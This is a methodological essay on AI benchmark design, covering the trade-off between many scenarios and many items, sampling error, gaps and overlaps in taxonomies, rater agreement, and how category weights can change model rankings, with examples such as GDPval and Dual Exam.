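| Who is asking | Partner at the buyer's law firm | Credit officer at the lender |
| Reasoning | Interpretation, rule-application | Interpretation, calculation |
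| Language | English | English |
| Source of files | Fictional | Fictional agreement, published accounts |

Before writing more items, the builder should decide which tags will get their own scores, because each value reported for those tags needs enough items. The other tags can still help people find items. If readers keep asking for results by one tag, such as document type, the next version could use that tag as its main division. The existing items will already be tagged, so the builder can regroup them without relabelling.

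## Breadth against depth on a fixed budget

A benchmark builder with a fixed budget can write a few items for many scenarios or many items for a few. Spreading the items gives a better estimate of how a model does across the whole field, while concentrating them gives a more reliable score for each scenario covered. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they decide how many schools to visit and how many pupils to test in each. Their method, two-stage sampling, also works for benchmarks.

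### The best number of items per scenario

Suppose the builder draws k scenarios at random from a long list and writes n items for each. Chance affects the model's average score in two ways. The draw may include too many scenarios that the model is good at, and the items within a scenario may be easier or harder than usual. Let B be the variance of the model's true scores between scenarios, and W the variance of its results between items within a scenario. Averaging n items divides W by n, and averaging k scenarios divides everything by k:

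variance of the mean score = (B + W/n) / k

Writing more items per scenario reduces only the W/n part. Even with unlimited items, a variance of B/k remains, and only more scenarios can reduce it.

Each scenario costs S to set up, which includes finding experts, gathering typical documents and agreeing on how to score the answers. Each item then costs I. The total cost is k(S + nI), so a budget of C pays for C / (S + nI) scenarios. Substituting this for k gives:

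variance of the mean score = (BS + WI + BIn + WS/n) / C

The first two terms don't depend on n. As n grows, BIn rises and WS/n falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of items:

n = √((S/I) × (W/B))

The builder should write more items per scenario when scenarios are expensive to set up or when items within a scenario vary a lot, and fewer when the scenarios differ a lot from each other. The best number of items per scenario doesn't depend on the budget, so a builder whose budget doubles should double the number of scenarios and keep the same number of items in each.

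### A budget of 1,000 hours

The following numbers are invented. The model's true scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between scenarios, so B is 0.15², or 0.0225. Items are pass or fail, and the model passes about 70% of them in a typical scenario, so W is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Setting up a scenario takes 20 hours, and each item takes two hours to write and check.

The best n is √(10 × 9.33), or about 10. Each scenario then takes 40 hours, so 1,000 hours is enough for 25 of them. The table compares this design with others that take about the same total time. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, in percentage points.

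| Scenarios | Items in each | Hours | Standard error of the overall score | Standard error of one scenario's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 990 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| 33 | 5 | 990 | 4.4 | 20.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 20 | 960 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| 12 | 30 | 960 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 90 | 1,000 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Both extremes do badly. Setting up 45 scenarios takes 900 of the 990 hours and leaves time for only 45 items. With five scenarios, there are 450 items, but about 90% of the remaining variance comes from which five the builder happened to draw.

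No other design in the table measures the whole field better than the 25-scenario design, but it can't support a claim about any one scenario. Each scenario has only ten items, so the standard error of its score is 14.5 points. If a model passes seven of the ten, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 98%.

The overall error changes little between 5 and 20 items per scenario. Going from 10 items to 20 raises it by less than half a point but cuts the error for a single scenario by almost a third. A builder who expects readers to ask about particular scenarios should choose fewer scenarios with more items each.

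### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the builder draws scenarios at random, but few builders do. Many choose scenarios they can find data or experts for, and if models do unusually well in those, adding more scenarios chosen the same way won't correct the score. A builder can avoid this by listing more scenarios than the budget can cover and drawing from the list at random, perhaps within each branch of the taxonomy.

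If the builder tests every scenario on the list, choosing scenarios adds no sampling error, and B drops out of the formula. In the example, testing all the scenarios on a list of 25 lowers the standard error from 4.2 points to 2.9, but the score then describes only those 25 scenarios. If the builder draws k scenarios from a list of K, the B term is multiplied by 1 − k/K. With full coverage, the setup cost is fixed, and the builder only has to decide how to divide the items among the cells. Cells that count for more in the overall score, or whose results vary more, should get more items.

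The calculation also concerns one model's score, whereas most readers want to compare two models on the same items. The precision of that comparison depends on how much the gap between the models varies. If the same scenarios are hard for both models, most of B cancels out. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points between scenarios, and the models get different results on a fifth of the items. The best n rises to about 28, with 13 scenarios, and the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 for 25 scenarios of ten items.

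However, the gap between models can vary a great deal from one benchmark to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four safety benchmarks. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. This figure is imprecise because there were so few models and benchmarks, but it suggests that a builder can't assume breadth is unnecessary for comparing models.

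Adding items doesn't reduce every kind of error. When a language model scores the answers, it may consistently favour one system over another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding judges, not items, reduces this error. If a judge's favouritism typically shifts a score by 3 points, a benchmark with a single judge will have an error of about that size however many items it has.

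A builder rarely knows B and W in advance, but can estimate them from a pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small study with varied items, varied prompt wording and repeated attempts, then using the results to predict the error of larger designs. For a scenario taxonomy, the pilot should also include several scenarios, because B can't be estimated from only one.

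### How thin is GDPval?

GDPval has at least 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, but its public set has only five per occupation, 220 in all. With the variances from the example, the standard error for one occupation would be about 8 points on the full set and 20 on the public one.

GDPval's tasks are expensive because a typical one takes an expert hours to complete and each went through an average of five human reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues also report that experts needed over an hour for each comparison between a model's work and a human's. When items are this expensive, it is better to cover more scenarios with fewer items in each. If an item in the example cost as much as setting up a scenario, the best n would fall from ten to three.

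By that standard, 30 tasks per occupation is far more than the overall score needs. With the example's variances, 30 would be the best number only if setting up an occupation cost about 96 times as much as adding a task. Experts had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, but recruiting them probably didn't cost that much. The extra tasks make more sense as a way to represent the variety within each occupation and to support claims about that occupation.

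The public set lacks that depth, with only five tasks per occupation, yet Patwardhan and colleagues published win rates by occupation for it. They ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, so each occupation's figure rests on 45 comparisons. If a model wins half its comparisons overall, and its true win rate has a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks, the standard error would be about 15 points, twice what 45 comparisons on separate tasks would give. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) likewise concludes that covering an occupation requires more sampling than the five public tasks provide.

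In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the open model GLM 5.2 once on each of the 220 public tasks, five per occupation, and had another model compare the results with an expert's work. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert on four of five tasks for nurse practitioners but only one of five for registered nurses. This gap is weak evidence that the model suits advanced nursing better than ordinary nursing. If its true success rate were 50% in both occupations, a gap at least this large would still appear about 11% of the time, and the 44 occupations provide hundreds of pairs in which to find one.

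The main comparisons in *Joules-to-GDP* pool the occupations into 13 categories. To check how stable the rankings were, Zeinali and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, each time removing one random task from every category and ranking the categories again. The overall order barely changed, but first place often did. The leading category for expert time saved per unit of energy stayed first in only 40% of the trials, and the leader for net dollar value per unit of energy in 77%. The data are enough to separate high-ranking categories from low-ranking ones, but not always to identify the best one.

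### GDPWorks: more occupations instead of more tasks

*Joules-to-GDP* also introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks written by the data company Snorkel AI. It covers 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers, which brings the combined total to 80. Its tasks take experts a median of 4 hours and include a median of six reference files, compared with 2.3 hours and one file for GDPval's public tasks.

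Snorkel AI could instead have devoted the 83 tasks to the 44 occupations in the public set, giving each nearly two more. The table shows the estimated effect of each choice, using the example's variances and assuming that all 83 tasks belong to the new occupations.

| Design | Occupations | Tasks per occupation | Standard error of the overall score | Standard error of one occupation's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
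| GDPval's public set | 44 | 5 | 3.8 | 20 |
| With 83 tasks in the same occupations | 44 | about 7 | 3.5 | 17 |
| With GDPWorks | 80 | 5 in the old ones, about 2 in the new | 3.3 | 20 in the old ones, 30 in the new |

Breadth was the better use of the 83 tasks because it slightly improves the overall estimate and adds kinds of work that were missing. Adding depth would have helped little, since seven tasks are still too few to judge a model on one occupation. But GDPWorks can't show how well a model does the work of an environmental scientist. Zeinali and colleagues also caution that GDPWorks doesn't represent occupations in proportion to their share of GDP, and they exclude it from their own results.

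Other benchmarks have just as few tasks per domain. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests models on 70 spreadsheet requests from professionals in 13 domains, or about five per domain. Gemini 4 Argon did best, meeting every criterion in 38.3% of attempts. Covering 13 domains makes the test more varied, but a separate score for each would be mostly noise.

Cheaper items would allow more depth. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) used synthetic benchmarks for individual occupations and compared the results with GDPval's for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, which is too low for synthetic items to replace expert-written ones, although noise in GDPval's occupation scores may account for part of the disagreement. A builder could use synthetic items to find occupations where models seem weak, then pay experts to write more items for those occupations.

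### Diversity and stable rankings

Breadth may also make model rankings less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive if changes that should not matter can reorder the overall ranking.

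For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt's irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score towards chance without changing which model does best on the task, so it mainly reduces the task's influence on the average. They searched for the combination of changes that reordered the models most. Across seven benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. In the worst case, 54% of model pairs swapped places on OpenLLM, a leaderboard of six very different tasks, compared with 11% on GLUE, whose nine tasks are more alike.

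These are worst cases, in which the search could remove almost all of a task's influence. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, the figure for OpenLLM fell to 13%. A builder who makes reasonable changes to the weights will probably see a result closer to the lower figure.

Other benchmarks, including HELM, rank models by how often each beats the others. With this method, adding a model can change the order of the existing ones. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, models A, B and C compete on nine tasks, and A and B tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model is added, B beats it on all nine tasks and A beats it on six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although their results against each other haven't changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind if voters may rank the candidates in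 any order.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible ranking of models. They look for conditions under which a majority vote gives a consistent ranking, and adding new models doesn't change the order of the existing ones. One such condition is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it. In their tests on HELM's version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, this condition held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or about 41%.

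The result is encouraging, but it may not hold for scenario taxonomies, because the voters in these tests were metrics, such as accuracy and speed, rather than kinds of work. A builder could run the same check with scenarios as voters, but would have to repeat it as new models appear.

Unstable rankings are a poor reason to narrow a taxonomy. As Zhang and Hardt note, a benchmark that copies one task many times is perfectly stable, but it measures only that task. If models rank differently in law and nursing, the overall ranking has to depend on how much weight each field gets. The builder should fix the weights before seeing any results, and publish separate scores for law and nursing if each has enough items.

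### Cutting a benchmark down

Research on shrinking existing benchmarks seems to suggest that a few items are enough. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's score on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 selected ones. *Scales++* (2025) cites earlier work that found that HELM benefits from the diversity of its datasets but uses too many items. The formula predicts this pattern when W/n is already small compared with B.

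Small subsets are much worse at separating similar models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often a subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With ten items, no selection method reached 80% agreement for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reaching 80% for models with similar scores often took as many as 250 items, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a careful selection.

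The selection methods also depend on results from earlier models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 items per model. When the new models resembled the old ones, drawing items at random and using the old results to predict the full score cut the error by 37% compared with a plain average. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) treats the whole problem as this kind of prediction. But most methods did no better than the plain average when the new models were better than all the old ones, and builders usually test new models because they may be better.

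Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and conclude that no reduction is safe for every benchmark. They advise leaving a comparison unresolved when the remaining items can't separate two models. They also suggest that builders publish compact benchmarks from the start.

This advice needs some care when applied to a new benchmark of professional work, because the builder has no earlier results with which to select items, and dropping finished items saves the cost of running them but not of writing them. Most of these methods also aim to preserve the overall score or ranking. If models that write good discharge summaries have also written good referral letters, a method may drop the letters as redundant. The shortened benchmark would then miss a new model that writes good summaries but poor letters. A builder who shortens a benchmark should therefore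 set a minimum number of items for each cell and choose them at random within the cell.

### Which cells to report separately

A cell should get its own published score only if its margin of error is smaller than the smallest difference that would change a reader's decision. The 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors, so the number of items needed for a margin m is:

n = 3.84 × W / m²

| Margin of error | Items needed when W = 0.21 |
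|---|---|
| ±5 points | 323 |
| ±10 points | 81 |
| ±15 points | 36 |
| ±20 points | 21 |

Partial-credit scores usually vary less than pass/fail scores. If an item's score has a standard deviation of 20 points, W is 0.04, and 16 items are enough for a margin of ±10 points. All-or-nothing scoring, as in Harvey's legal benchmark, may reflect the work better, but it requires more items per cell.

Suppose a 15-point advantage on one kind of letter would change which model the hospital chooses. Its five referral letters give a margin of ±40 points, so it shouldn't publish a separate score for them. If it divided its 200 items equally among the five cells, each would have a margin of ±14 points, and it could report all five scores. GDPval's full set has a margin of ±16 points per occupation, just over the 15-point limit.

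The items also have to represent the cell. MedHELM's ClinicReferral has enough items for a margin of about ±5 points, but they all test a single decision about one clinic, so that margin doesn't apply to the whole subcategory. The builder should label such a score with what the items test.

Cells that fail the rule can be combined with their neighbours in the taxonomy. Five GDPval occupations in the same sector have 25 public tasks between them, which gives a margin of ±18 points for the sector. The builder should decide which cells to combine before seeing the results, to avoid choosing combinations that favour a particular model. The builder can still publish plain counts for individual cells, such as "three of five", which help readers find examples without suggesting precision.

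To compare two models, the builder should test both on the same items, calculate the 95% margin of error for the gap between their scores, and call the comparison unresolved if the gap is no larger than the margin. Even if two models were equally good in all 44 occupations, about two occupations would show a gap larger than the margin by chance.

The number of items can vary by scenario. In the 1,000-hour example, the builder could write five items for each of 15 scenarios and 80 for each of the three where mistakes would do most harm, which would take 990 hours. The standard error of the overall score would rise from 4.2 points to 5.7, but those three scenarios would each have a margin of error of ±10 points. The overall score should be the average of the 18 scenario scores, because averaging over items would give the three larger scenarios 76% of the weight.

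## Finding gaps, overlaps and uneven weights

Once a builder has assigned items to scenarios, several checks need no outside data. Experts can judge the categories and name work that has no place in them. Two people can sort the same items separately to see whether the categories overlap. The builder can also use simple arithmetic to find how much each cell counts towards the overall score, which is often more or less than intended.

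### Asking a panel what belongs on the list

Psychologists who design tests often use the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, describe how it works. Each expert on a panel rates a test question as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If e of the N experts choose "essential", the ratio is:

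content validity ratio = (e − N/2) / (N/2)

The builder of a taxonomy can ask experts whether each category is essential and calculate a content validity ratio from their answers. The ratio is 1 if everyone chooses "essential", 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If 24 of 29 experts call discharge summaries essential, the ratio is (24 − 14.5) / 14.5, or 0.66, where 14.5 is half the number of experts.

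Small panels need a higher ratio because they agree by chance more easily. If ten experts chose by coin toss, eight or more would pick "essential" about 5% of the time, and eight votes give a ratio of 0.6. In a panel of 29, 20 or more would do so about 3% of the time, and 20 votes give a ratio of only 0.38. Lawshe therefore published a table of minimum values for panels of different sizes.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. The experts in the study by Milano and colleagues were ten psychology graduate students, who rated questions from personality tests. They may have known enough to recognise a question about extraversion, but ten medical students would be poor judges of what a billing office does. Suppose the hospital's panel has 24 doctors and five billing clerks, and only the clerks call letters to insurers essential. The ratio is then −0.66, and the hospital would drop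 work that the clerks do every day. Calculating the ratio separately for each occupation can avoid this.

Even a well-chosen panel rates only what is already on the list, so the builder also has to ask an open question, such as "What did you do last week that isn't on this list?" MedHELM's team extended its list using clinicians' written comments.

The builder can estimate how many tasks are still missing by asking two groups separately to list them, and then applying the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first group names 20 tasks, the second names 15, and ten are on both lists. The second group named half of the first group's tasks, so it probably named about half of all the missing ones, which puts the total near 30. The two groups found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number will be higher if both groups tend to name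 the obvious tasks and forget the dull ones. The estimate also excludes tasks that nobody in either group does.

### Searching for gaps within a category

A category can contain many items and still cover only one version of the work. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that helps find such gaps in about 70,000 items from some 20 public benchmarks. A user describes a use in plain words. A language model drafts three test questions for that use, the tool finds the items closest to them in meaning, and a model removes those that are clearly off-topic.

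To look for gaps, the team held each of 20 skills fixed and varied one feature, such as the programming language, to get about six variants per skill. A model then judged which of the retrieved items were fully relevant.

| Skill | Well-covered variant | Relevant items | Poorly covered variant | Relevant items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | Python | 87% | Go | 10% |
| Debugging code | Syntax error | 87% | Memory leak | 27% |
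| Writing an email | Follow-up | 88% | Thank-you | 39% |
| Translating a text | Into Chinese | 60% | Into Arabic | 28% |
| Writing a story | Fantasy | 76% | Historical fiction | 52% |

A company whose programmers work in Go would learn little from a "coding" score based on these benchmarks. The gap for memory leaks may matter more, because memory leaks are harder to notice than syntax errors.

These percentages describe the items the search returned, rather than the whole collection, so a variant with 30 suitable items could get as high a percentage as one with 3,000. The method therefore finds nearly empty cells, but it can't measure how uneven the fuller ones are.

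The model that judged relevance could also be lenient. It accepted every item retrieved for "summarize as legal memo", which is surprising for a collection of mostly general benchmarks. It may have counted questions on legal topics as relevant. When ten language-processing practitioners checked samples of the retrieved items, their average ratings were close to the model's for some kinds of request, but for one set their average was 0.58 out of 1 and the model's was 0.88. The main pattern is probably real, because Diddee and colleagues found similar gaps with a plain keyword search.

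A builder can do the same check by hand on a small benchmark. For referral letters, the hospital could record each item's specialty, urgency, patient age and note length, then count the items with each value. If all five of its letters concern adults with headaches, the cell covers only a small part of the category it is named for.

### How benchmark builders choose their items

Such gaps often begin with how builders collect items. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They treated each benchmark's items as a sample from all the items it could have used, and recorded how the builders drew that sample.

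| Sampling method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: defining the range of tasks and deliberately choosing items across it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keeping items that meet set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: taking datasets that are easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: defining the range of tasks and drawing from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

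The convenience row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. In its results, the 27.0% is in addition to the 12.3% that used nothing else, but in its recommendations, 27.0% is the total.

The review also found that 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some items from earlier benchmarks, and that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reused items keep design choices that were made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles large numbers.

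They recommend random or stratified sampling. Stratified and targeted sampling both require a list of categories first, but in targeted sampling the builder chooses the items and may favour cases that are neat or easy to score.

The review covers papers published between 2018 and 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than projects like GDPval. Its categories also took some judgement to apply. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

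### Sorting the same items twice

A builder can measure agreement the same way in a sorting trial like the one suggested for law and finance. The two people sorting the items should not see the categories the writers intended. Suppose two nurses sort 100 invented items into three of the hospital's cells. The rows show the first nurse's choices and the columns show the second's.

| | Factual question | Reply to a patient | Discharge summary | Total |
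|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual question** | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| **Reply to a patient** | 8 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| **Discharge summary** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | 38 | 32 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 82 items, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. The first nurse chose "factual question" for 40% of the items and the second for 38%. If they had sorted at random in these proportions, both would have chosen it for 0.40 × 0.38, or 15.2%, of the items. The same calculation gives 9.6% for replies and 9.0% for summaries, so the expected agreement is 33.8%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the nurses achieved:

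kappa = (0.82 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.73

That is a fairly good result overall, but all 18 disagreements involve the same two cells. Among the 70 items that both nurses placed in one of those two, kappa is only 0.48, probably because a patient's message asking whether two medicines are safe together fits both cells. The builder could add a rule that messages from patients always count as replies, then have two new people sort the items.

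Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. In a study by Diddee and colleagues, human raters gave one set of retrieved items an average relevance of 0.96 out of 1, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.10. When nearly every answer is the same, the agreement expected by chance is very high, so a few disagreements bring kappa close to zero. The full table is therefore more useful than any fixed threshold for kappa.

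### Near-duplicate items

Items can also overlap within a category. *Dual Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on tasks ranging from route planning to scientific computing, has 200 items on social situations such as bargaining and managing shared water. They come from only 40 templates, and the paper warns against treating the items as independent.

The loss depends on how strongly results within a template are correlated. If k items have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent items. With five items per template and a correlation of 0.5, each template is equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent items. The 200 items would then be equivalent to about 67, and margins of error based on 200 would be too narrow.

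Searching for long runs of shared words and listing each item's source document both find many near-duplicates. For example, MedHELM's sample items for clinic referrals and for scheduling use the same patient's note. Some duplicates are deliberate. Bean and colleagues recommend including reworded versions of items because models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The builder can keep these versions, average the scores in each group, and count the group as one item.

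### Scenarios whose scores move together

The same formula applies to whole scenarios. The builder tests a set of models and calculates the correlation between their scores for each pair of scenarios. If models that write good discharge summaries also tend to write good referral letters, the correlation is high. With k scenarios and an average correlation of r, the effective number of scenarios is:

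k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This comes from the variance of an average. If each scenario's scores have variance V across the models, the average of k uncorrelated scenarios has variance V/k. A positive correlation r between scenarios raises this to V(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number is the number of uncorrelated scenarios whose average would have the same variance.

Twenty scenarios with an average correlation of 0.3 have an effective number of 20/6.7, or about 3. Even 100 scenarios with that correlation would have an effective number of only 3.3. The overall score therefore mostly reflects what the scenarios have in common, such as a model's general ability. A lead in most of the 20 scenarios is also much weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. The effective number doesn't show which scenarios are redundant, and it doesn't mean that 17 of them could be removed.

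Another way to count is effective dimensionality, which *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses to estimate how many separate ways models differ from each other. It depends on the square of the correlation, so it would give about 7 for 20 equally variable scenarios that all correlate at 0.3. When scenarios are nearly identical, effective dimensionality and the effective number agree closely. For example, the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, have an average correlation of 0.95, which gives an effective number of about 1.05, and *BenchScope* reports an effective dimensionality of 1.1.

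They also found that a benchmark's category names are a poor guide to how varied it is. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software functions, has 20 categories, but these fall into seven groups, with similar results within each. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, yet its tasks separated models in far more ways. A hundred of its tasks that used one code library were almost as varied as a hundred that used seven. A benchmark builder may therefore add more variety by changing what the model has to do than by adding subjects.

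The correlations depend on which models the builder tests. Scores on a mathematics benchmark and a story-based reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 across a selection of 188 well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the mix of model sizes. A hospital choosing between a few leading models can't assume that scenario scores will be correlated among those models just because they are correlated across weak and strong ones.

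Scenarios with too few items have noisy scores, which can make them look more independent than they are. If the true correlation between scenarios is 0.8 but half the variation in each measured score is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. Twenty scenarios would then appear to count as 2.3 independent ones, when the true figure is 1.2.

### When overlap is a fault

Overlap is a problem when it unintentionally counts the same evidence twice. Sha and Zhao studied version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks. Two of them, MMLU-Pro and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), had a correlation of 0.96, so whatever they both measured received about a third of the total weight. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place.

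In professional work, many scenarios need the same skills. Discharge summaries and referral letters both require a model to pick out what matters in a patient's record, so a model's scores on the two will probably be correlated. A hospital should still test both, because different people read them and a mistake in one could have different consequences from a mistake in the other. A covenant check can reasonably count towards both a law score and a finance score, as long as the overall score includes it only once.

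When two scenarios overlap, the builder can ask whether any reader would act differently on their separate scores. A hospital that might allow a model to write discharge summaries but not referral letters needs a score for each. If nobody can describe a decision that depends on the difference, the builder can merge the scenarios.

Sector scores can also overlap because they share items. *Capability Indexes Methodology*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, describes separate indexes for law, healthcare and finance. All three use the same four benchmarks, but the weights differ and the knowledge questions are specific to each field. One of the four, AutomationBench-AA, makes up 15% of the healthcare index, where it represents patient support and operations. Its tasks come from finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. High scores on all three indexes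 therefore partly reflect performance on the same tasks, which makes them weak evidence of ability in three professions.

The opposite mistake is to combine tests that share only a name. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism and again on related items from HellaSwag, in which models complete a text. Some of the best models on the first test were close to the worst on the second, so an average of the two scores would not show how well a model does either task.

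### How weights reverse a ranking

Suppose two models have these scores in three sectors, and 70% of the benchmark's items are in health, 20% in law and 10% in finance.

| | Health | Law | Finance | Equal weights | Weighted by items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both averages are correct, but B is ahead when each sector counts equally and A is ahead when each item does. A's score is 0.60 plus 0.2 times the weight on health, so A overtakes B when health gets more than half the weight. Publishing this threshold is more helpful than defending one set of weights, because readers only have to decide whether health should get more than half.

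Scores under equal weights also depend on how the builder drew the categories. If the builder split health into hospital care and family medicine, and each model scored the same in both, equal weights would produce a tie at 0.70 even though the models' answers were unchanged.

### What to base the weights on

If a builder doesn't choose weights, each category counts in proportion to its number of items. Those numbers usually reflect which items were easy to write or find, as with the hospital's 160 factual questions. They make sense as weights only if the builder set them to match something else, as the makers of a licensing exam do.

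Otherwise, the weights, like the choice of sectors, should depend on the claim the score is meant to support. Equal weights help find weaknesses across many fields. Weights based on employment or wages suit claims about the economy, though the builder must first match items to occupations. Weights based on usage logs suit claims about what people ask models to do now. A company could use its own figures, as the hospital did with its staff's requests.

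Harm is harder to turn into a weight, because the builder would need to estimate how often a mistake happens, how much damage it does and how likely someone is to catch it. Even then, an average lets good results in one cell make up for dangerous ones in another. If the hospital gave 10% of the weight to preparing chemotherapy, a model that failed every such item could still score 85.5% overall by getting 95% on the rest. A minimum score for that cell would protect patients better.

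Benchmarks can also penalise harm when scoring each item. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives no credit for an AutomationBench-AA task if the model breaks a mandatory rule, however much of the task it completed. In the company's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, any serious invented claim reduces the task's score to zero. The penalty then depends on what the model did, whereas a weight treats every failure in a cell as equally harmful.

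### How much the mix matters in practice

Changing the weights in *Dual Exam* moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash, while GPT 6 Astra stayed first. The benchmark compared ten models on 1,088 items, nearly half of which involve physical tasks such as finding a valid route through a building. Its main ranking counts every item equally, whereas the reweighted ranking counts the four domains equally. The domain scores below combine the published scores for each category of task.

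| Domain | Share of items | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 48% | 14.9 | 21.2 |
| Digital | 23% | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Social | 18% | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| Scientific | 10% | 44.0 | 24.5 |
| **Overall, by items** | | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| **Overall, equal domains** | | 23.2 | 20.8 |

Gemini did better in three of the four domains, but DeepSeek won under equal weights because of its large lead in science. A domain's influence on a ranking depends on both its weight and how far apart the models' scores are in that domain. If all models scored about the same in science, it would hardly affect the ranking even if it counted for half the total score.

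The new ranking isn't necessarily better, because weighting the domains equally makes each scientific item count almost five times as much as a physical one. DeepSeek's second place therefore depends heavily on 109 items. According to the paper, the changes in rank don't establish statistically significant differences between the models.

Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the top model still changed in 12% of the trials. The leaderboard has 4,576 models, so a small change can easily put a different one first. But the original leader ranked only 441st in mathematics, which would matter to anyone who chose it for calculations.

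Other rankings change little when the weights change. *DashArena* (2026) compared eight models on building interactive charts and reports from data. When every topic counted equally, only two models swapped places, and their margins of error already overlapped. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use software tools in long financial tasks, changed the weights of its scoring measures rather than its domains. Leaving out any single measure made at most one pair of its 13 models swap places, and the top three stayed the same.

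The difference probably comes from how similar the tasks are. All of DashArena's tasks require the same kind of product, so a model that handles one topic well is likely to handle the others. A taxonomy that covers nursing, contract law and banking is more like Dual Exam, so its weights will probably matter.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that agreement with an existing leaderboard checks sensitivity but doesn't measure accuracy. If most of a benchmark's legal items concern one type of contract, reweighting its sectors won't reveal that imbalance.

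### A single score or a profile

The main Artificial Analysis index gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. If every question counted equally, general ability would make up 78% of the index and science 2%. The fixed weights avoid this, but the total can still hide large differences between categories. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which had a total of 26.0 but scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general ability, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A company that wants help with reports and one that wants help with research would draw opposite conclusions from the category scores, but both would see the same total.

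A profile by sector avoids much of the argument about weights. In the example of models A and B, a hospital should choose A, while a law firm or bank should choose B. Only someone who wants one model for all three sectors has to decide how much each sector counts, and even then the weights don't affect which model comes first if one leads clearly in every sector.

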